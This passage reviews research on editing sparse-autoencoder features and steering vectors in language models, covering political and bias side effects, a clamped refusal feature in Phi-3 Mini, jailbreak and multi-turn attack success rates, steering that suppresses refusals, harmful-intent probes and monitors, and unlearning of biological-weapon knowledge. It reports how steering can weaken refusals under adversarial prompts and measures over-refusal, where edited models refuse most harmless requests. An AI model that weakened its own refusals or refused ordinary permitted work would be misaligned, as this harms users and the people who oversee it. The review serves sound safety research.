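Raising the factor for the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. The label might lead a reader to expect the opposite, since a model that is more aware of gender bias ought to show less of it. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the edited model may overemphasise gender in its answers, which BBQ counts as bias. They also point out that a feature's label does not indicate which way it pushes the model.

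The same edit raised the age bias score by 13%, more than it raised the gender bias score. The feature activates on texts about men and women in various professions, which give no reason to expect an effect on questions about age. This was one of the first measured off-target effects of editing an SAE feature.

Both figures compare a factor of −5 with a factor of 5. A developer would mainly want to know how each factor changes results from those of the unedited model, at 0, but these totals combine the two changes.

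### Abortion and immigration

The opinion questions gave larger effects. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. These seem to be percentage points, because Durmus and colleagues elsewhere describe a fall from 25% to near 0% as a decrease of 25%. Both effects went in the direction the feature labels suggested, and they were probably too large to be noise.

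The labels were much less useful for predicting the features' effects on immigration answers. One of the 29 features responds to the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, but over the full range it changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature, which does not appear to activate on texts about immigration, raised that share by 21.6%. A feature for political neutrality raised it by 24%, an effect that is also hard to guess from the label.

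The anti-abortion feature may affect answers about immigration because opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics. An edit that makes the model answer like an opponent of abortion may make it answer like a conservative in general. Durmus and colleagues also suspect that the concepts behind the features are correlated. But this explains the effect only in hindsight, and someone choosing features by their labels would still have picked the immigration feature to change answers about immigration.

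### Two features that reduced bias

Some of the broad effects were welcome. Turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality, or one for multiple perspectives and balance, tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories, with the largest reductions for age, disability and physical appearance. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced the age score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. Unlike the gender and age results, this comparison starts from the unedited model, so it is closer to what a developer needs.

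The neutrality feature also slightly reduced BBQ accuracy, possibly because the edited model answers "unknown" more often, which is right when the text leaves the question open but wrong when the text gives the answer. This explanation fits the multiple-perspectives feature less well, since accuracy held steady across the range, and that makes its result more impressive. However, Parrish and colleagues warn that a low bias score does not prove that a model is unbiased. BBQ has only about 25 templates for most categories, all based on stereotypes found in the United States.

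Cho and colleagues later found something similar in other models. They chose features whose strength while the model was answering correlated with correct answers, ignoring the features' labels. For BBQ in Llama 3.1 8B, these features included one labelled "themes of neutrality and balance in discourse". In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying the chosen features raised accuracy on open questions from 59% to 66%, and on settled questions by about a point.

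They also tried the reverse, subtracting features that correlated with wrong answers. Subtracting a single feature did almost nothing, and subtracting one at every layer cut accuracy on the settled BBQ questions from 75% to 12%. Strengthening a helpful feature worked much better than removing unhelpful ones, at least on this test. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove flattery by switching off a flattery feature.

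### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Durmus and colleagues attribute the surprises to how they chose their features. They selected each feature by the texts that activate it, and they write that there is "no inherent reason" for these to match the feature's effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues had warned of this mismatch but had not yet seen it. The age bias and immigration results are fairly good evidence that it happens.

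Several features shifted answers on their own topic in the direction their labels suggested. But the labels were a poor guide to how strong an effect would be and what else would change. Both matter for safety, because an edit has to stop a behaviour without changing others.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied the mismatch directly in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes, then computed two scores. The input score is high if the tokens that activate the feature are on that list. The output score is high if amplifying the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," makes a token on the list much more likely.

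Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced readable sentences about hair.

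High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, while features in the middle tended to score low on both. Sonnet's SAEs were trained at the middle layer, so if Sonnet resembles Gemma in this respect, that could be one reason its features' effects were hard to guess. But the output score only tracks particular words, so a feature that made a model more flattering in general might score low on it.

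Choosing features by output score raised the score of SAE edits at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 on AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored 1.08.

### Prompting has side effects too

Off-target effects count against editing features only if other methods have fewer of them. Durmus and colleagues made a small comparison with prompting. They wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, telling Claude to hold views ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and then asked it the questions about both topics. The table gives the percentage of answers that opposed abortion or immigration.

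| View given in the prompt | Abortion prompt: against abortion | Abortion prompt: against immigration | Immigration prompt: against immigration | Immigration prompt: against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 13.1 | 40.9 | 6.4 | 38.7 |
| Generally in favour | 12.8 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 29.6 |
| Mixed | 46.5 | 34.2 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| Generally against | 83.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Strongly against | 68.1 | 48.5 | 55.2 | 51.0 |

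Between the lowest and highest figures, the abortion prompts moved answers about abortion by 70 points and answers about immigration by 35, or 50% as much. The immigration prompts moved answers about abortion 44% as much as answers about immigration. For the anti-abortion feature, the off-topic effect was 43% of the on-topic effect (21.6 points against 50). By this rough measure, editing the feature was about as precise as writing a prompt. Durmus and colleagues don't say in their appendix which method is better. They also suggest there that part of the spillover comes from how Sonnet associates political views, regardless of the method used to change them.

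### Noise and the edited question

Ten samples per question give a noisy estimate. If the model chooses an option half the time, the standard error for one question is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over a hypothetical 400 questions would reduce it to 0.8 points. Noise of that size wouldn't account for a change of 21.6 points, but it could matter for the immigration feature's 3.9-point effect. Selection could also matter, because 29 features and nine BBQ categories give 261 pairs, and some of the most striking results may partly reflect chance.

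The edit also applied to the whole prompt, including the question. A higher bias score could therefore come from a change in how the model processed the description of the two people, as well as from more prejudiced answers. Durmus and colleagues suggest editing only the response tokens. Cho and colleagues did almost this, starting at the last token of the prompt, so their BBQ gains did not depend on changing how the model processed the question.

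All the tests were multiple-choice, which is a bigger problem for measuring sycophancy than political opinion. Flattery largely shows in the tone and emphasis of free text, and a model that can choose the right option can still praise a user's wrong answer.

### No test of flattery or harmful requests

Although the 29 features included ones for empathy, agreement and refusal, none of the tests could show whether editing them made Claude flatter users or help with crimes. The usable range probably carries over to these features, because it held for them on MMLU and PubMedQA. The mismatch between labels and effects is also a reason to distrust a label such as "sycophantic praise" or "scam emails" until someone has measured what the feature does. The effect sizes do not carry over. Neither does the success of the neutrality feature, because a model that takes a balanced view of two strangers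 may still agree with whatever its user says.

The comparison between prompting and editing may also be different for sycophancy. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering vectors, which do not use an SAE, increased sycophancy more than prompts did, although they were much worse than prompts at making a model play a role such as Marie Curie. This result shows how easily an edit can make a model more sycophantic, but leaves open whether an edit can make it less sycophantic.

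*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) did measure sycophancy as a side effect, also using steering vectors, on small open models. Suppressing refusal so that the models would answer harmful requests also made them significantly more sycophantic. Across all the edits, reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a test of general ability would have been of little use for detecting this side effect.

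## Phi-3 Mini: strengthening a refusal feature

The test of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet measured side effects but included no harmful requests. At about the same time, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft were testing harmful requests on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model that the company had already trained to refuse them. For *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they looked for a feature that makes the model refuse, turned it up, and counted how often the edited model refused harmful and harmless requests. A 2025 revision added a second model and a comparison with a system prompt.

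The Phi-3 Mini researchers amplified a refusal feature rather than suppressing a feature for unwanted behavior. Cho and colleagues later did much the same in Gemma 2 2B, where refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The Phi-3 experiment shows this trade-off in more detail.

### How they found the feature

O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. It keeps the 32 strongest features on each token. The training text, about two billion tokens, was mostly web pages but included real chats and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because the SAE there had a far lower training loss than their SAEs at other layers. The lower loss is a reason to trust the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that layer 6 is a good place to control refusal. Arad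 and colleagues found that features with a strong effect on the output were more common in late layers, at least in Gemma 2.

The researchers looked for candidate features by asking Phi-3 Mini to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these features to 12, one at a time, and gave the model 250 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. Many WildGuard prompts use role play or hypothetical scenarios, which makes the safe ones harder to tell from the unsafe ones.

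This search ranks features by their effects, so it doesn't rely on labels. It also shows that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. All 52 features were active during a refusal, but only 13 raised the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused, some by less than a percentage point.

Strengthening feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. Feature 20528 had the second-largest effect, with refusal rates of 84% on unsafe prompts and only 18% on safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues used 22373 for their main experiments because it increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most, although 20528 was more selective.

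The 250 prompts came from the same WildGuard test set that the researchers used for their main results. Choosing the best of 52 features on some of the test prompts slightly inflates the final score, but this effect is far too small to account for an increase of nearly 40 points.

### Choosing 10 and 12

The clamp values 10 and 12 are absolute strengths, whereas the Sonnet experiments used multiples of a feature's observed maximum. In early trials, the model's answers mostly began to change above 10. O'Brien and colleagues chose 10 as a balance between safety and usefulness, and 12 for cases where safety matters more.

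These values seem to be far above the feature's usual strength. In a separate experiment, the researchers multiplied the feature's existing strength instead. They used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Multiplying the strength by 100 raised refusals of safe prompts from 22% to 33% but left refusals of unsafe ones unchanged. Multiplying it by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

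O'Brien and colleagues say that feature 22373 "mediates" refusal, meaning only that editing it reliably changes the model's behaviour in a way people can interpret. This matches the second of the four claims, that editing a feature changes the output. It does not establish whether Phi-3 Mini normally uses this feature to refuse. Because two different features can each produce refusals, the researchers suspect that ordinary refusals do not depend on any single feature.

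### What the extra refusals cost

The table shows the results for feature 22373. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The last row gives the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

| Measure | No edit | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, unsafe prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
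| WildGuard, safe prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 90.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% |

At a clamp of 10, the refusal rate rose by 32 points for unsafe WildGuard prompts and by 35 for safe ones. The gap between the two rates shrank slightly, from 52 points to 50, and at a clamp of 12 it fell to 28. The gap should have widened if the edit had helped the model recognise harm, so the feature seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general.

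The tradeoff is even worse when most requests are harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe. At WildGuard's rates, a clamp of 10 would stop about three more unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 340 more safe ones. The real number of wrong refusals would probably be lower, because some of WildGuard's safe prompts are written to look suspicious, but few developers would accept anything close to that ratio.

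### Lower scores without refusals

The model's benchmark scores were lower because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused to answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked the benchmarks for refusals and found none.

On MMLU, the edited model chose option C far more often than any other, although correct answers are spread almost evenly across the four letters. Accuracy fell in every subject, including those with nothing to refuse. With the feature clamped at 12, accuracy fell from 82% to 40% in high-school geography and from 77% to 39% in astronomy. Random guessing would score 25%, so the overall drop from 68.80% to 35.98% removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

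The SAE's reconstruction error does not explain the drop in benchmark scores under steering. When the researchers passed activations through the SAE without editing any feature, MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores rose slightly. In the steering experiments, they also added the reconstruction error back, which removes that small loss.

To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, they then amplified feature 216, which makes the model talk about philosophy. They had found this feature in the same Molotov cocktail refusal. With it amplified, Phi-3 Mini answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with a discussion of Kant, and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature.

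If strengthening a philosophy feature does as much damage as strengthening a refusal feature, the editing method is a more likely cause than a special connection between refusal and general abilities. A clamp this strong changes the activations even on a geography question, and may push them outside the range that later layers can handle. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests instead that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought.

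This is still a guess. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not know why performance on unrelated tasks drops while the text stays coherent, and they tested only one unrelated feature. Pushing the activations equally far in several random directions would show how much of the drop comes from the size of the edit alone.

### Longer conversations, and a simple system prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request when asked directly may still comply after several turns of conversation. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten turns to get a harmful answer from Phi-3 Mini. They ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics, including malware, vaccine misinformation and a racist manifesto.

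Clamping the feature to 12 cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 33%, but the effect varied by topic. For malware, the rate fell from 80% to 41% at a clamp of 10 and hardly changed after that. For Molotov cocktails, most of the drop came between 10 and 12. At 12, the model also refused two thirds of WildGuard's safe prompts.

The revised paper compares clamping the feature with using a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. The prompt told Phi-3 Mini to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content, and to refuse when a user keeps asking for the same thing in different ways. The attacks' average success rate fell to 29.36%, slightly lower than with the stronger clamp, and benchmark accuracy hardly changed. But the prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

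With about 500 conversations in each condition, a three-point lead is roughly one standard error, so the prompt and the clamp did about equally well. But the prompt did much less damage to the model's knowledge and arithmetic, leaving both almost intact. The clamp did clearly better on single prompts, where the model refused 90.65% of unsafe WildGuard prompts at a clamp of 10, compared with 69.5% with the system prompt.

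The multi-turn figures also vary too much between runs for fine comparisons between methods. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues report another run with the same system prompt in which 71.2% of attacks succeeded. The two runs differ by 42 points, while the largest effect of clamping was only 23 points. They attribute the difference between runs to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The WildGuard and benchmark results are better evidence.

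A much larger comparison also favours prompts. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods of bringing a given concept into the answers of two Gemma 2 models, including two that steer with SAE features. They also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety. No method that edits activations beat a prompt at bringing in the concept without causing more side effects overall. They did not try to make the models refuse more, so the result may not apply directly to refusal, but it is a good reason to test a prompt before building an SAE.

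### Smaller edits and edits that switch on only when needed

Some of the appendix results are more encouraging. One experiment tested strings of text that an automatic search had found to break refusals. Clamping features 20528 and 22373 together to only 4 reduced the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose by two. This trade-off is far better than in the main experiments. However, the search had targeted the unedited model, and an attacker who could run it against the edited model might find strings that still work.

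The small clamp may also be too weak for other kinds of attack. When another language model kept rewriting the harmful request, clamping feature 22373 alone to 4 reduced the average success rate only from 91% to 87%. Clamping it to 12 reduced the rate to 10%.

Another way to limit the damage is to edit the model only when a prompt looks dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate model from WildGuard's creators to classify each prompt, and applied the clamp of 12 only to those it marked as unsafe. This avoided most of the damage while keeping most of the increase in refusals of unsafe prompts. Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, and its MMLU accuracy was 66.2%.

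Much of the result depended on the classifier, which was needed to separate harmful from harmless prompts because the feature could not. The classifier was tested on its own creators' test set, and it was also used to judge whether the answers were refusals. A developer with such a classifier could return a fixed refusal to every prompt it flags, without an SAE. Editing the feature might still be useful for borderline prompts, where a fixed refusal would be too crude, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this use.

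They repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found two refusal features with the same procedure. Clamping the better one to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 73% and of safe ones from 3% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by about two points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. At a clamp of 3, refusals of unsafe prompts reached 82%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 7%. Llama therefore shows the same pattern as Phi-3 Mini. The side effects of a modest gain in refusals may be acceptable, but the model breaks down at a clamp not much higher, and a developer would have to find that point by testing.

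### Does changing one safety behaviour disturb another?

Over-refusal is one example of a wider problem, in which an edit aimed at one safety behaviour also changes others. Three studies measured this more systematically, but they used steering vectors rather than SAE feature edits, so they are only indirect evidence about features like 22373.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity an edit can have. General specificity means the edited model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviours, and robust specificity means it keeps these even under adversarial prompts. Clamping feature 22373 did badly on the first two, because benchmark scores fell and the model refused many safe requests.

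Goyal and Daumé studied the opposite edit, meant to reduce over-refusal. They left out SAEs because earlier comparisons had found that SAEs steered less well than simpler methods, and because SAEs often lack a clear refusal feature, depending on the text they were trained on. They tested five ways of computing a steering vector on four open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Most of the edits worked as intended. The models answered more of the harmless requests they had previously refused, and their MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly held up. On plainly worded harmful requests, they usually remained about as safe as before. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one method lowered the safety score on such requests only from 0.97 to 0.94, but on adversarial versions the score fell from 0.55 to 0.32. All five methods lowered the adversarial score in all four models, even when their training examples included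 correct refusals of harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that adversarial wording makes the model represent a harmful request much as it represents a harmless one. When they compared activations, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that pushes the model to comply with everything in that region will also make it comply with the disguised requests. A developer who tested only ordinary harmful requests would have concluded that the edit was safe.

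The benchmark by Siu and colleagues, originally called SteeringControl, covers more behaviours. They edited refusal, bias and hallucination in three small open models, then measured everything else across 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects in a score called entanglement:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

*y_d* is the unedited model's score on dataset *d*, *y′_d* is the edited model's score, and the sum covers the *n* datasets outside the target behaviour. If an edit changes one of four scores by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, its entanglement is 10 points. Because the differences are squared, improvements count as much as harm, so an edit with high entanglement is imprecise but not necessarily dangerous.

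Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, including sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. Some effects would have been hard to predict. Edits against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, and reducing one kind of bias could make another worse. Applying an edit only to prompts that resembled its target often reduced the side effects without removing them, much as O'Brien and colleagues found with their classifier.

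Siu and colleagues tested removing refusal but not strengthening it, partly because the unedited models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts, and partly because adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything. Phi-3 Mini nearly did when O'Brien and colleagues clamped both of their refusal features to 12, refusing 99% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 90% of safe ones.

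Steering with harmless-looking features or vectors can also weaken refusals. O'Brien and colleagues saw this during their search, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports it for vectors.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such effects in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, towards various traits and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. For each model, they also computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In five of the six models, the more a trait's vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced harmful compliance under adversarial prompts, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no clear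 relationship.

Each of these correlations is based on a small set of traits, but Li and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. When they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector had less effect on harmful compliance. This is much better evidence than the correlations alone, and it suggests that removing that part could make steering safer in practice. The fix may be incomplete, however, because *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* concludes that no single known direction reliably captures the part of a vector that harms safety.

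Sycophancy was one of the traits whose vectors pointed away from the refusal direction, and steering towards it generally made the models comply with more harmful requests. Siu and colleagues had found that removing refusal makes models more sycophantic. If the relationship is roughly linear, subtracting a sycophancy vector should make a model refuse more requests, possibly including harmless ones. SAE features for the two behaviours may not overlap in the same way, but anyone who edits a model to reduce sycophancy should measure its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before and after.

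## Gemma and other open models: detecting harmful requests and removing weapons knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues got some of their best results with Phi-3 Mini when a separate classifier decided for which prompts to edit features. An SAE might be able to replace that classifier, since a feature that responds to harmful requests could be used to detect them without being edited. Researchers have also tried to use features for dangerous topics to remove knowledge, so that a model could not answer questions about biological weapons even if it failed to refuse. Linear probes for detection and fine-tuning for removal are simpler or better-established alternatives.

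### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported mostly negative results on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Their main test was detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if the model would have complied.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it learns from. A probe limited to a few SAE features has fewer chances to do this.

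The 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

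Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

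Some of the gap comes from information that the SAE loses. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well as the original probe on familiar data but lost 0.048 on unfamiliar data. If this figure is in AUROC, the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, because only the Alpaca prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

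### Why the SAE probes did worse

The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Alternatively, the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability research, and their team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

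This decision also rested on other negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns in a dataset.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He would not have expected a probe on a few features to generalise much better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE had split the activations perfectly into concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people choose a probe's features based on their understanding of them. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't.

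I find no conflict between the two positions once the question is narrowed.

For detecting harmful requests, this evidence favors the linear probe, regardless of why the SAE failed. However, one classification task cannot settle whether SAEs represent the model's concepts accurately.

Better training may narrow the gap between SAE probes and probes on the original activations. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a new training objective substantially improved SAE probes on unfamiliar data, although they still did worse.

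### Linear probes also make mistakes

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so even a probe with an AUROC near 1 needs a threshold before it can flag harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

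*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations were about 82% accurate overall, but at one layer their accuracy on HarmBench was only 43% or 65%, depending on which token's activations they used. SAE features were also vulnerable to accidental differences between datasets.

Probes are still attractive because they need so little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found them competitive with fine-tuned classifiers at detecting jailbreaks used to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

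### A monitor built from SAE features

The most favourable result for SAE detection comes from *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It uses SAE features from Qwen3Guard, a model trained to judge whether a complete text is unsafe, to judge text as it appears. The monitor typically uses the 32 features that best separated safe from unsafe examples. On each token, it adds up the features' strengths, giving more weight to the features that separated the examples better, and stops the answer when the total passes a threshold.

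The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts the monitor caught with the share of flagged texts that were unsafe. The monitor averaged 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses, compared with 84.4 and 77.7 for the version of Qwen3Guard it was built on.

The monitor's lead over Qwen3Guard on responses comes entirely from one of three datasets, SafeRLHF, where the monitor scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard 63.2. Qwen3Guard scored higher on the other two. Fang and colleagues chose features using examples from public safety benchmarks, so the monitor may be tuned to those benchmarks' definitions of harm. They did not list a plain linear probe trained on the same examples among the competitors, so it is unclear whether the SAE was responsible for the improvement.

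SAEs might also help a model resist attacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports using SAE directions to strengthen a language model against harmful adversarial prompts without reducing its general reasoning ability.

### How chat training changes what features respond to

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether this second stage creates new features or changes when existing ones are active. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only moderately worse than the base models', which suggests that most of the old features remained useful.

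For Gemma 2 2B, researchers looked for features that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They made one list of 64 features from the base model's activations and another from the chat model's, using the same SAE. Only five features were on both lists. Chat training had apparently made a different set of existing features respond to harmful instructions.

To test whether these features matter for refusal, Galichin and colleagues combined each list into a single direction, fitted as closely as possible to the model's known refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat list reduced the share of safe answers to harmful instructions from about 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base list reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat direction to harmless prompts made the model refuse about half the time, but adding the base direction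 almost never did.

This is causal evidence for a mixture of 64 features, but it doesn't show that any one of them is the refusal feature. The direction from the top feature alone had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.51 for all 64 (identical directions would score 1). Some of the difference between the two lists may also come from prompt formatting, which differed because base models have no chat format.

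The result is another reason to recheck feature labels after chat training, because a label assigned using the base model may no longer describe what the feature responds to.

### Removing weapons knowledge: WMDP and RMU

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned the material. Templeton and colleagues reported no edits to their biological weapons feature, but Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to unlearn related knowledge in two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).

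They used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It covers subjects related to biological weapons, including genetics and virology. The questions are only a proxy, since answering them is not the same as being able to make a weapon.

The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 44% of the questions correctly, but guessing would give 25%. To find questions it could answer without guessing, Farrell and colleagues put the options in all 24 orders and kept the 172 questions that it got right every time.

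They compared SAE edits with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes some of the model's weights. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

*h* is the activation in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the activation in the original model. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text, *x_f*, towards a vector of size *c* in a random direction *u*. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on ordinary text, *x_r*, close to their original values.

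### Why zeroing failed and a negative push worked

Farrell and colleagues first edited a single feature in Gemma 2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They tested the edit on a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still assigned a probability above 99% to the correct answer. When they clamped the feature to about −20 wherever it was active, the model assigned more than 99% to a wrong answer. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until the clamp value went below −30.

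The experiment doesn't establish why zeroing failed. A likely reason is that other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE misses, still carried enough information for the model to answer. A clamp of −20 also moves the activation much further than zeroing does, five times as far where the feature's strength is 5.

The model was confident in C, but a model that had simply lost the fact should be unsure which option to choose. This one behaved more as if the edit had pushed it towards a different answer.

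Farrell and colleagues tested whether the feature directions mattered. They used the original features to decide when to edit, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well, so the chosen features seem to have served mainly to detect when to disrupt the model.

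Editing 10 to 50 SAE features could lower Gemma 2 2B's WMDP score about as far as RMU did. The edits caused more errors than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE training or the editing method would have to change a lot before SAEs could compete with RMU.

### Guardrails that switch on for certain prompts

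Farrell and colleagues edited a feature wherever it was active, even on one word of a harmless text. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that calculates the share of tokens in the whole prompt on which at least one selected feature is active, and edits only if that share is unusually high.

Suppose the selected features are active on 20 of a prompt's 50 tokens, a share of 40%. If only 5% of ordinary texts have a share above 30%, the researchers could set the threshold at 30%. This prompt would exceed it, so the method would clamp all the selected features to a large negative value on every token.

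Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 522 WMDP biology questions that the unedited model answered correctly for every order of the answer choices, so its baseline score is 100%. They chose the MMLU questions the same way.

| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Selected MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
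| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% |

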